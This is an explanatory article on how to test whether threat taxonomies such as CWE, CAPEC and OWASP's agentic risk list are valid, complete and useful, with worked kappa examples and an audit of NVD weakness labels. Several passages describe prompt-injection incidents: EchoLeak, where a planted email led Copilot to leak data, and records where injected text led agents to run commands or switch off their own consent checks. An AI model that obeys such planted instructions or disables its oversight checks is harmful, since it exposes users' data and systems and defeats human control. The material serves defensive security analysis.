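# How to tell whether a taxonomy of agentic AI threats is valid, complete and useful

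## What a threat taxonomy is and how one can be tested

A threat taxonomy is a set of named, defined categories for sorting threats, weaknesses, attacks or failures. Software security has relied on such taxonomies for many years. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw in design and code, and public records of software vulnerabilities routinely carry a CWE label. More recently, several organisations have published taxonomies for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that pursue a task by taking actions through tools, often over many steps. An agent that can read a mailbox, search a company's files and send messages can go wrong in more ways than a program that only answers questions, and the new taxonomies are attempts to name those ways.

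Most of these lists rest on expert opinion. The experts may well be right, but a list that looks authoritative can still fail in practice. Two analysts may file the same incident under different headings, a common attack may fit no heading, or a team may apply the list faithfully and defend its systems no better than before. Evidence can establish whether a list fails in each of these ways, but no single kind of evidence can establish all three.

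### One incident, four things to classify

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's emails and files, by sending that user a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. The email contained instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, and produced an answer that passed confidential details to the attacker's server. The user did not have to click on anything. The researchers reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

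EchoLeak, as its finders called it, was therefore a demonstrated incident, which shows that harm is possible, and not a realized one, in which a real party suffers harm. Criminals are now trying the same approach. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

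An analyst who wants to classify EchoLeak must first decide whether to classify its weakness, technique, failure or harm. The weakness, meaning a type of flaw in design or code, was that Copilot placed a stranger's text alongside the user's own material, and the underlying model could not reliably tell content from commands. The technique, meaning the way an attacker pursues a goal, was prompt injection, which is placing text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The failure was that the assistant followed the attacker's instructions. The harm was the loss of confidential data, which remained hypothetical in this case.

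These four vary independently. A poisoned web page could exploit the same weakness as a poisoned email. The same email technique could make an agent with different tools delete files instead of leaking them. A thief with a stolen password could cause the same leak with no AI involved.

EchoLeak can be labelled in several ways. The researchers who found it called it an "LLM scope violation", which describes the failure. It would also fit "agent goal hijack", an entry in the list of agentic risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that entry as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions, which combines a failure with a technique. The labels do not conflict, because they classify different aspects of the event.

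The label in the official vulnerability record, however, changed while the scheme and the flaw stayed the same. In August 2025, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy held by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the weakness as CWE-77 (command injection). The version in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), last updated in November 2026, lists it as CWE-74 (the broader injection category). GCVE also shows two different severity ratings, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

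### Validity, completeness and usefulness

A taxonomy is valid if its categories mark real differences that matter for its stated purpose. Suppose a team uses a taxonomy to choose safeguards, and it separates "goal hijack" from "tool misuse", in which an agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm. If the distinction is valid for that team, safeguards that stop one threat should be noticeably less effective against the other.

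A taxonomy is complete if its categories leave no threats out. To test this, one can collect incidents that its makers did not use when they wrote it and count how many fit a category. A high count is useful only if the categories are narrow enough to tell incidents apart, because a list with the single entry "unwanted behaviour", or any list with a catch-all "other", covers every incident.

A taxonomy is useful if it improves defenders' decisions, so that they find more threats, fix the right things sooner or waste less effort than defenders who have a different list or none. Testing this requires comparing groups of people, which takes far more work than labelling incident reports.

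Agreement between analysts is the easiest evidence of a taxonomy's validity to gather, but it is not enough on its own. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which people who label the same items independently give the same labels. When it is poor, the taxonomy is less valid because the number of incidents in a category depends on who counted them. But analysts can agree on categories that serve no purpose. They could sort agent incidents by day of the week with almost perfect agreement, and the result would not help anyone choose a safeguard. Analysts can also agree because they share a mistake, for example when they all learned the same doubtful rule from one instruction manual.

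What counts as a mistake in a taxonomy depends on its purpose, so two taxonomies of the same things can both be sound without being interchangeable. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) illustrates this with computers. A buyer who cares about processing power needs categories based on processor, memory and operating system efficiency. A buyer who cares about how people will use the machine needs categories based on the user interface and on how many applications run at once.

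The same holds for the poisoned email. The engineers who must repair Copilot need to know the weakness, while a monitoring team looks for the technique and an insurer asks about the harm. Completeness also depends on the list's purpose. Omitting stolen passwords leaves a gap in a list of all routes to a data leak, but not in a list of flaws peculiar to AI agents. Usefulness depends on the reader, because a list that helps a newcomer learn the field may not help an expert with an afternoon to review one system.

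### How far two analysts agree

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two raters agree. It flatters them, because some matches would occur even if both labelled at random. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce. For example, two analysts might label 100 agent incidents using two categories.

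| | B: goal hijack | B: tool misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: goal hijack | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: tool misuse | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on 60 + 20 = 80 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at the same overall rates. Each chooses goal hijack 70% of the time, so both would choose it in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of cases, and both would choose tool misuse in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the analysts achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

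Researchers often describe kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". These bands are a convention from the 1970s, and no experiment ties the cut-offs to the point at which labels become good enough for a given job. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, even when the analysts agree on the same 80 incidents out of 100. If the 20 disagreements are split 10 and 10 as before, but the analysts agree on 40 goal hijacks and 40 tool misuses, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60, which is "moderate". If they instead agree on 75 goal hijacks and 5 tool misuses, chance agreement is 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.22, which is "fair".

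Asking how the disagreements would affect a decision is more informative. In the original table, both analysts report 70 goal hijacks and 30 tool misuses, so a manager who only wants to know which problem is more common gets the same answer from either of them. But a manager who sends each incident to a specialist team would route one in five differently depending on who labelled it. Agreement is lower for tool misuse, the rarer category. At least one analyst chose it for 40 incidents, but both chose it for only 20 of those.

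Kappa in this form also assumes that every incident gets exactly one label, but agent incidents often fit more than one. For the poisoned email, one analyst might record both a hijacked goal and a data leak, while a colleague records only the hijacked goal. They disagree if their sets of labels must be identical, but agree if one shared label is enough. A measure of overlap would score their agreement at one half.

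One way around this is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate kappa for each. Simple percentages are misleading here because they count the categories that both analysts left empty. If a list has ten categories and two analysts each tick a different one, they still agree on the other eight, which gives 80% agreement without any shared labels. An agreement figure for multi-label data therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also handles missing labels and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

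### Precision, recall and three kinds of coverage

Kappa measures agreement without assuming that either rater is right. Sometimes, though, researchers have a reference set of labels they have decided to trust, and they want to know how well a person or a program reproduces it. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that receive the label. Suppose that analyst A's labels in the table above are the reference, and that a program labels all 100 incidents as goal hijacks. Its recall for goal hijack is 100%, since it finds all 70 cases, and its precision of 70% looks respectable, but its recall for tool misuse is zero. Errors in the reference labels affect both measures, so a study that reports precision and recall should also report how reliably people produced those labels.

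"Coverage" is a confusing term because security writers use it for three different fractions. Incident coverage is the share of observed incidents that fit at least one category of a taxonomy. It bears directly on completeness, though it only counts incidents that someone noticed and recorded. Control coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories for which a defender claims a detection or a safeguard. It describes the defender's protections as the defender reports them. Guidance coverage is the share of listed threats that a framework document, such as a government standard, addresses.

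A high score on one of these does not imply a high score on the others. A company can claim a safeguard for every category of a list that omits half of what goes wrong. The safeguards may also fail. Copilot already had a filter against prompt injection when Aim Security's researchers got an email past it, so a chart of control coverage could have shown that threat as covered at the time.

### Formal criteria, and a taxonomy that its author graded

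Information systems researchers have tried to specify what a good taxonomy must satisfy before anyone uses it. Nickerson and colleagues had reason to do so, because they examined 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies and found that 30 did not identify their method. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The characteristics of a dimension must be mutually exclusive (no object has two) and collectively exhaustive (no object has none). Their example taxonomy sorts mobile phone applications. One of its dimensions is time, with the characteristics "synchronous" and "asynchronous", and another is the direction in which information flows. Mobile television is synchronous, and its information flows only towards the user.

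This definition allows weakness, technique, failure and harm to be treated as four dimensions, so the email in the Copilot case can take one value in each without conflict. A flat list that mixes all four kinds of entry breaks the rule of exclusivity, which is one reason analysts so often want to give an agent incident several labels.

In Nickerson and colleagues' method for building a taxonomy, the designer first identifies who will use it and for what purpose. From these the designer derives a "meta-characteristic", the overall theme that every category must follow from. The designer then works in rounds, each time either starting with real objects and grouping their common features, or starting with concepts and looking for objects that fit them. The rounds stop when a set of ending conditions is met.

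Eight of these conditions are objective. The designer must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, and every characteristic must have at least one object under it. The last round must not have added, merged or split any dimensions or characteristics, or merged or split any objects. The taxonomy must have no duplicate dimensions, no duplicate characteristics within a dimension, and no duplicate combinations of characteristics.

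Five further conditions are subjective. The taxonomy should be:

- concise enough to grasp, with perhaps five to nine dimensions;
- robust, meaning that it separates objects well enough to be of interest;
- comprehensive;
- extendible when new kinds of object appear;
- explanatory, so that an object's place in the scheme tells people something about it.

Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that conciseness and robustness can conflict. They write that the five qualities are necessary for a useful taxonomy but may not be sufficient, and that the only sure way to learn whether a taxonomy is useful is to watch others use it over time. None of the thirteen conditions requires a second person to apply the categories. Eight years later, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that researchers applied the method inconsistently and without enough transparency,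 and called for more guidance on evaluation.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project from Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, classifies the people who might misuse an AI model, not the failures of agents. It is meant to make developers state which attacker they have in mind before they test a model for dangerous capabilities. It describes attackers by six attributes, such as technical sophistication, money and time, which are divided into 29 tiers in total. Some of the tier boundaries are based on data. The money tiers draw on the costs of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, and the time tiers draw partly on 272 terrorism cases with known planning periods.

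Zhang then concludes, mostly by argument, that all thirteen conditions are satisfied. Zhang considers the condition that each characteristic must have at least one object under it met because each tier has a "plausible threat actor type", and the condition that no dimension repeats another met because the six attributes are conceptually distinct. But whether money and infrastructure vary separately among attackers is an empirical question, and Zhang gives no figures on it. Zhang also doesn't report any independent raters.

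Zhang applies the scheme to two invented profiles, and the resulting labels are hard to reconcile with the definitions. One profile is a radicalized graduate researcher with "minimal experience with AI systems beyond the basic consumer interfaces". Zhang places this person in the second tier of technical sophistication, for people who deploy and control their own models, although the first tier, for those who prompt through existing interfaces, seems to fit better. The other is a criminal group with "intermediate technical fluency", which Zhang rates as Advanced, one tier above Intermediate. Zhang also gives the group the tier for infrastructure that an attacker owns and controls, although the group rents its infrastructure. A second rater using only the written definitions might well have chosen differently on all three labels.

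Zhang searched the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and copied out every description of an attacker, from a "low-skilled actor" to "professional hackers". These phrases would also have allowed a harder test, in which two people independently assigned tiers to them, marked the ones too vague to place, and calculated kappa for each attribute.

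## CWE: do vulnerability records get the right weakness label?

Doubts about whether a security flaw has one correct label are older than CWE. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) followed biology in defining a taxonomy as a system that lets someone identify a thing uniquely, so two animals of the same species always fall into the same groups. The early flaw taxonomies they examined did not meet this definition, because the same flaw could fall into several classes depending on the analyst's viewpoint and how abstractly the analyst described the system.

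Suppose a program copies a long message into a block of memory too small for it, and an attacker uses the overflow to run code. The programmer may call the flaw a missing length check, while the designer of the operating system may call it a failure to stop the computer from running data as code. Both descriptions are right, so a taxonomy that contains both classes needs a rule for choosing between them.

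Ten years later, Bishop helped design a scheme that sorts vulnerabilities by the conditions that must hold for them to exist (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006, *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification*). One vulnerability can therefore belong to several classes without ambiguity. CWE leans towards a single label instead. MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains it, asks labellers for the most specific entry that describes the root cause.

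### How CWE arranges weaknesses

MITRE began sorting software weaknesses in 1999, when it launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each CVE record describes one vulnerability in a particular product. According to MITRE's *History*, the first groupings were good enough for that list but too rough to describe what code-checking tools could find. CWE grew out of this work and marked its twentieth anniversary as a public project in September 2026. Version 5.0, announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) on 28 October, contains 956 weaknesses.

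CWE arranges weaknesses in a four-level hierarchy. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* distinguishes the lower three levels by how many of five aspects an entry specifies: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource.

| Level | Aspects specified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract entries | CWE-284, improper access control |
| Class | 1 or 2 | CWE-77, command injection |
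| Base | 2 or 3 | CWE-78, operating system command injection |
| Variant | 3 to 5 | CWE-95, eval injection, in which a program runs outside text as code |

The ranges overlap, so counting aspects does not always settle an entry's level.

Each entry is also marked Allowed, Allowed-with-Review, Discouraged or Prohibited for use as a label. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) recommends base and variant entries wherever possible, and class entries only if nothing more specific is accurate. Pillars are rarely suitable. These rules answer part of Bishop and Bailey's objection, because they specify which level of abstraction a labeller should choose. They help less with the part about viewpoint, because a labeller must still decide which of several contributing mistakes is the root cause.

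MITRE has never claimed that one arrangement of CWE suits everyone. In 2008 it compared CWE's two main views, one for developers and one for researchers, which group the same weaknesses differently. In version 5.0 it added a way to record which aspects an entry focuses on, and a relationship called "Overlaps" for entries that cover some of the same ground. MITRE describes this overlap as uncommon.

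### An audit of 15,556 labels

The organisation that assigns a CVE number can supply a weakness label, and analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may add to or change it. Researchers and toolmakers often assume the label is correct. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, August 2026) tested that assumption on 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software, disclosed between 2017 and 2026. The study used vulnerabilities with a public fix because the fix shows what was wrong, whereas a description often covers only what an attacker can do.

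CVE-2026-26014 illustrates the difference. The affected software encrypted messages with AES-GCM, a standard method that needs a different number, called a nonce, for each message encrypted under the same key. It chose nonces at random, so two messages could receive the same one. An attacker who finds a repeat can recover the key that authenticates messages and use it to forge them.

The NVD labels this flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. The key does leak, but the root cause is nonce reuse, which has its own entry, CWE-323. A developer who looks up past cases of CWE-323 will miss this one, and counts of CWE-200 will mix a cryptographic mistake with ordinary data leaks. The label could also lead a developer to tighten the rules on who may read the data, which would not stop nonces from repeating.

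To look for such errors on a large scale, Nong and colleagues built CWEAgent, which combines several language models. It works in four steps:

1. A model rewrites the definition of each of the 842 entries that MITRE allows as labels into eight fixed fields. These include the root cause, the trigger, the security property that fails, the effects, and the neighbouring weaknesses that people confuse with it.
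2. For each vulnerability, another model fills in the same fields from the description, security advisories, the fix and the code.
3. The program narrows the 842 entries to a short list and scores each candidate from 0 to 100, favouring causes over consequences and specific entries over broad ones. If its confidence is low, it gathers more evidence, for up to three rounds in all.
4. A model from a different developer, the "Arbitrator", compares the chosen label with the NVD label and judges whether any disagreement amounts to an error.

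In the nonce case, the leaked key belongs under effects and the repeated nonce under root cause, which lets the method separate CWE-200 from CWE-323. The team did not train CWEAgent on NVD labels because it would have learned the labeling habits they wanted to check.

The team validated the labelling and the judging separately, on 100 cases each. For the labelling test, two team members kept only vulnerabilities where both agreed that the NVD label clearly captured the root cause. CWEAgent gave that exact label in 85% of cases, and either that label or a defensible alternative in 92%. GPT-5.4-mini, which does most of CWEAgent's work, matched the exact label in only 46% of cases when given a single prompt, so the step-by-step design helps a great deal. But the test excluded contested labels, and the full set of records contains many of them.

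The other test contained 50 wrong NVD labels and 50 correct ones. The Arbitrator was correct in 90% of cases. Its scores imply that it flagged 43 labels as errors, 42 of them correctly, and missed the other 8 wrong labels. The two authors who set the reference verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.84.

Applied to all 15,556 records, CWEAgent produced these results:

| Verdict | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
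| The two labels match exactly | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The labels overlap, for example because one is broader | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The labels differ, but both are defensible | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The NVD label is right and CWEAgent is wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

The overlapping and defensible labels together make up 31.37% of the records. The 15.30% in the last row are CWEAgent's mistakes, so 49.70% is not the NVD's accuracy. If the Arbitrator's verdicts are right, more than 96% of NVD labels are at least defensible.

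The rate of exact matches is also low because CWEAgent chooses only among allowed entries, while 2,536 of the vulnerabilities, about 16%, carry labels that MITRE discourages or prohibits and so can never match. Without those vulnerabilities, the rate would be about 59%. Discouraged labels are seldom wrong, but they are often too broad to help anyone who needs to know what to repair.

### How many labels are wrong

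Two authors checked all 564 flagged labels by hand, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.87, and confirmed 434 as errors. That is 77% of the flags, well below the 98% the Arbitrator achieved in its test. Wrong labels made up half of the test cases but only a few percent of the real records. When errors are that rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to the number of real errors found.

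The 434 confirmed errors amount to 2.8% of the records, but the true share is probably higher. The hand review covered only flagged labels, and the Arbitrator had missed 8 of the 50 errors in its test. The Arbitrator must also accept a disagreement as defensible if the evidence clearly supports CWEAgent's label, before it considers whether the NVD label is wrong. An NVD error that CWEAgent had corrected could therefore be classed as a defensible alternative rather than an error.

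The most common error, at 23.1% of the confirmed cases, was to label a consequence instead of the cause, as with the repeated nonce. In another 21.3%, the labeller chose the right family of weaknesses but the wrong member. For example, CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, is labelled as a write outside a block of memory, although the program only read outside it. The public description mentions an "overflow" without specifying a read or a write, so a careful labeller who relied on it could easily have made the same mistake.

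The 434 errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and in 80.5% of cases the right label belongs to a different family from the wrong one. Only the confusion between reading and writing recurred often enough to stand out, so a short list of corrections would not fix the rest.

Nong and colleagues also conclude that labelling has worsened over time, but their evidence is weak. The share of labels that were exact or defensible fell from 86% for 2017 to 78% for 2026. Most of that fall comes from CWEAgent's own errors, which rose from 13% to 19%. The share of labels that the evidence contradicts rose from 1% to 3%, but it peaked at 6% in 2019.

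CWEAgent is also unreliable on some types of weakness that matter for agents. For authorization errors, which concern what a user or program is allowed to do, it got 51% of 201 records wrong. The low rate of exact matches there, 18%, is therefore weak evidence about the NVD.

The audit does not measure how often two trained analysts would choose the same CWE entry from the same evidence. Both kappa values measure agreement on verdicts about existing labels. In a side study, three people with security knowledge labelled vulnerabilities from scratch, taking a median of 4.2 minutes each, but the paper reports only their speed. So it is unclear how much of the imprecision comes from hurried labelling and how much would persist among careful analysts because the CWE entries overlap.

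### Different organisations, different labels

By mid-2025, the CVE programme had authorised 458 organisations, including software companies and research groups, to assign CVE numbers. Nong and colleagues found that the rate of exact matches varied more between these organisations than between years, programming languages or levels of severity, with a spread of roughly 70 percentage points. The fifteen organisations in their table have a spread of only 45 points, from 39% for Red Hat to 84% for Wordfence. The others each contributed 20 records or fewer, so the 70-point spread must depend on very small samples.

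The spread may reflect the kinds of flaws each organisation handles rather than how careful it is. Wordfence protects WordPress websites and probably sees mostly web flaws, which are easier to label. Across all organisations, labels for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, were an exact match 89% of the time. Nong and colleagues attribute the differences between projects and between languages to their mix of weaknesses, but they don't report that mix for the assigning organisations. A fair comparison would use the same type of flaw for each organisation.

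Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities*, found that the NVD and Red Hat gave different labels to 44.3% of the vulnerabilities that both had labelled. This figure counts every difference equally, including cases like their example, where the NVD chose CWE-787 (writing outside a block of memory) and Red Hat chose CWE-119, a broader entry for memory errors. The later audit suggests that many of the differences are of this kind, in which neither label is wrong.

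Severity scores show a similar pattern. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 vulnerabilities that both the NVD and the assigning organisation had scored on eight measures, such as how complex an attack would be. For 73% of the organisations, the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one measure. The same organisation sometimes gave different scores to vulnerabilities with identical descriptions. The researchers asked the scorers about these differences and found that some were justified, so disagreement alone does not prove a mistake. It still causes trouble for people who reuse the data, because the accuracy of a model trained on one source could fall by 40% when applied to another.

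### How a counting rule changed a ranking

Both weakness labels and severity scores feed into the CWE Top 25, MITRE's annual ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

danger score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency is the number of records with a given label, and severity is their average severity score. MITRE rescales each so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

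Until 2025, MITRE converted labels to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses that the NVD commonly uses before counting them. If a label was not in the set, MITRE replaced it with the nearest broader entry that was, or dropped it if there was none. For the 2025 list, which covers 39,080 vulnerabilities, MITRE counted the original labels.

The change pushed CWE-269, improper privilege management, off the list. It had 219 records under the new rule, because narrower entries beneath it, such as CWE-250 (running with unnecessary privileges, 88 records), were now counted separately. If MITRE had counted them all under CWE-269 as before, it would have had 633 records and would probably have kept its place.

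Both numbers are correct. A manager planning a course on privilege management needs the 633, because the course would cover every form of the mistake, while an engineer choosing a tool to detect one form needs the separate counts. But a reader who compared the 2024 and 2025 lists without knowing the rule could easily conclude that developers had become much better at managing privileges.

Label quality may also have improved less than MITRE's figures suggest. MITRE reports that discouraged entries fell from 10.19% of all labels the year before to 5.42% in the 2025 list, and takes this as a sign of better labelling. Part of the fall may come from dropping the old rule, which moved labels towards the broad entries that MITRE tends to discourage. Some of the improvement may still be real, since MITRE found a reduction under the old rule too. MITRE had also cleaned the data. It asked 281 organisations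 to review 9,468 doubtful records and received answers on 2,459. For one prolific organisation that often listed both a specific entry and its parent, MITRE deleted the parent.

A weakness can rank high even if attackers don't often exploit it. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) puts cross-site request forgery third and missing authorization fourth, although neither had any entries in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The formula gives higher scores to weaknesses that people report often and rate as severe. That may suit a developer who wants to prevent common mistakes, but it is a poor guide for a team deciding what to patch first. By late November 2026, MITRE had not announced a 2026 edition.

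### Can one entry cover prompt injection?

CWE has had an entry for prompt injection since November 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. It is a base entry whose parent is command injection (CWE-77), and MITRE allows it as a label.

In April 2026 MITRE collected the weaknesses most relevant to AI in a new view, CWE-1448. Only four of its 17 weaknesses are specific to AI: prompt injection, failure to check a model's output, unsafe model settings, and poor handling of inputs altered to fool a recognition system. The other 13 are older entries such as missing authorization and unnecessary privileges. MITRE writes in a note on the view that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them.

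CWE-1427, the entry known as "prompt injection", has this problem because prompt injection is a technique that several different weaknesses can make possible. MITRE advises labellers that another entry may be more suitable if the developer built prompts from untrustworthy third-party sources. This can happen in indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read later. The poisoned email that Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieved is such a case, so a labeller could reasonably decide that CWE-1427 does not apply, even though this is one of the best-known prompt injections. Copies of the official record have listed CWE-77 and CWE-74 instead, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss this case.

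Even one of the errors the audit confirmed by hand is disputable in this way. In CVE-2024-25639, an application displayed an AI model's answers without cleaning them first, so an attacker could use prompt injection to plant code in a web page. The assigning organisation chose two labels for cross-site scripting, and the NVD added CWE-77. Nong and colleagues count CWE-77 as an error because the attack involves no operating system command. MITRE later placed prompt injection directly under CWE-77, so the label seems broad but defensible.

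GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 19 vulnerability records with the new label as of mid-October 2026. Some of these records describe several mistakes. For example, CVE-2026-77931 describes a vulnerability in MoviePilot, an open-source program with an AI agent. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or in the data attached to a download. The agent would follow them, use a tool that could run any command, and mark the command as already confirmed, which bypassed a safety check. The command would then run with administrator rights.

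A developer could break that chain by separating outside text from instructions, restricting the tool, requiring a confirmation that the model cannot supply, or reducing the agent's privileges. The record lists only CWE-1427, although CWE also has entries for at least two of the other mistakes, operating system command injection and unnecessary privileges.

CWE allows for such cases because a record can have several labels. MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 include chains, such as a prompt injection that leads to code injection (CWE-94). In such a chain, CWE-1427 can label the first weakness. If it is the only label, the record leaves out the later weakness, which may be the one a developer can fix most reliably, because no known filter stops every malicious prompt.

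CVE-2026-78379, in a set of agent tools from Amazon, shows how much a single label can leave out. The tools asked a person for consent before running code, but a crafted prompt could make the agent pass a setting that disabled this check. The record's only weakness label is CWE-1427. It also has a command-injection entry from CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, which links to CWE. A developer reading both would not learn that the agent could turn off its own consent check.

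## CAPEC: what a catalogue's upkeep and use reveal

A CWE label records what is wrong with a product. MITRE's companion catalogue, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), lists the ways attackers exploit such weaknesses. According to MITRE's *About CAPEC*, the US Department of Homeland Security established the catalogue, and the first version appeared in 2007. Each entry is an attack pattern, which describes an approach that many attacks share and suggests how to defend against it.

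CAPEC's latest version dates from January 2023, but people still use the catalogue. Readers often trust a catalogue more if its maintainers keep adding to it or if well-known companies rely on it. Upkeep and use are easy to check, but they are only indirect evidence that a catalogue is valid, complete or useful.

### From an attack to the weakness behind it

CAPEC has three levels of pattern, which differ in detail much as CWE's levels do. A meta pattern describes a general approach, often not tied to a particular technology, and MITRE's *Meta Abstractions* recommends this level for reviewing designs. MITRE's *Standard Abstractions* explains that a standard pattern covers one technique, often a single piece of a full attack. A detailed pattern usually applies a technique to a particular technology and sets out the whole sequence of steps. For example, "sniffing attacks" is a standard pattern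 and "sniffing network traffic" is a detailed one.

Cross-site request forgery (CAPEC-62) shows how an attack pattern leads to a weakness. When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie and sends it with later requests to that site, sometimes even those triggered by another page. The attack works if the victim is logged in, the site accepts the cookie as proof that the user meant to make the request, and the attacker can work out what a valid request looks like. The attacker builds a link that, say, changes the email address on an account, and persuades the victim to click it. The browser adds the cookie and the site makes the change.

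*Security Taxonomy Hierarchy* (2026), which reproduces CAPEC's text, places this pattern under the meta pattern "exploitation of trusted identifiers". The listed consequences are gaining privileges, reading data and modifying data. The related weakness is CWE-352, the site's failure to check that the user intended the request. A developer who follows the link from pattern to weakness can fix the flaw by adding to each genuine form a secret token that the attacker cannot guess.

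Not every pattern has such a link. CAPEC includes social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people, but CWE has no matching weaknesses.

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that intruders use against organisations' networks. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* recommends CAPEC for modelling threats to applications, training developers and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. It recommends ATT&CK for hunting intruders, imitating known groups and comparing network defences. For example, a developer can use CAPEC-62 while designing a payment page, and a monitoring team that suspects an intruder of stealing session cookies could look up that technique in ATT&CK.

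### What the release notes count

CAPEC grew from 504 patterns in December 2015 to 527 in version 3.4, in December 2020, and 559 in version 3.9, in January 2023. That is an increase of 11% in about seven years. The release notes in MITRE's *News & Events* (2015), MITRE's *News & Events* (2017) and MITRE's *News & Events* (2023) also show how many patterns MITRE changed:

| Version | Date | Total patterns | Added | Deprecated | Updated |
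|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | November 2015 | 505 | 51 | 7 | 76 |
| 2.8 | December 2015 | 504 | 3 | 4 | 53 |
| 2.9 | January 2017 | 503 | 5 | 6 | 67 |
| 2.10 | May 2017 | 510 | 14 | 7 | 88 |
| 2.11 | August 2017 | 512 | 3 | 5 | 138 |
| 3.7 | February 2022 | 546 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| 3.8 | September 2022 | 555 | 10 | 1 | 214 |
| 3.9 | January 2023 | 559 | 4 | 0 | 56 |

The total number of patterns is a poor guide to how much work went into a release. Version 3.7 added no patterns, but MITRE updated 160 and reworked the definitions of 87 entries. The totals also don't always match the changes. Version 2.11 should have 508 patterns, given the additions and deprecations, but MITRE reports 512.

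Some of the most useful maintenance made CAPEC smaller. For version 2.9, MITRE deprecated six patterns and seven categories to discourage their use. One of CAPEC's main views groups patterns by mechanism, but some of its categories were closer to goals. For example, an attacker could steal data by sniffing traffic or by forging a request, so a category for stealing data would cut across the mechanisms. MITRE removed such categories, along with circular relationships between entries. This probably made the catalogue more valid, because analysts no longer had to choose between a mechanism and a goal.

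MITRE's reasons for deprecating individual patterns are less clear. In version 2.10 it deprecated seven while tidying the entries on cross-site scripting and obstruction, and added separate patterns for three kinds of cross-site scripting. New entries may have replaced older, overlapping ones.

The links to CWE changed more abruptly than the patterns did. MITRE removed 118 links in version 2.10 without giving a reason, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2020) reports that version 3.3 added 152. A tool that uses these links to find attacks relevant to a weakness could therefore return different results after an update, even if the software it was checking had not changed.

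### What users wanted and what they got

In July 2021 MITRE formed a user experience group in response to negative feedback about CWE and CAPEC, according to *Launched! CWE/CAPEC UXWG* (2021), an email exchange among board members. MITRE held its first CAPEC user summit the following February. In *CAPEC Entry Completeness and Quality*, Christey Coley told participants that MITRE was working on three problems: whether CAPEC covers the attacks people need, whether each entry has its important fields filled in, and whether the content is accurate, current and independently checked.

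Christey Coley, the programme's technical lead, presented a measure for only the second of these. The team had chosen 17 high-priority fields, so an entry with 16 of them filled in counted as 94% complete. This score doesn't measure how many attacks the catalogue leaves out or whether an entry's advice is good.

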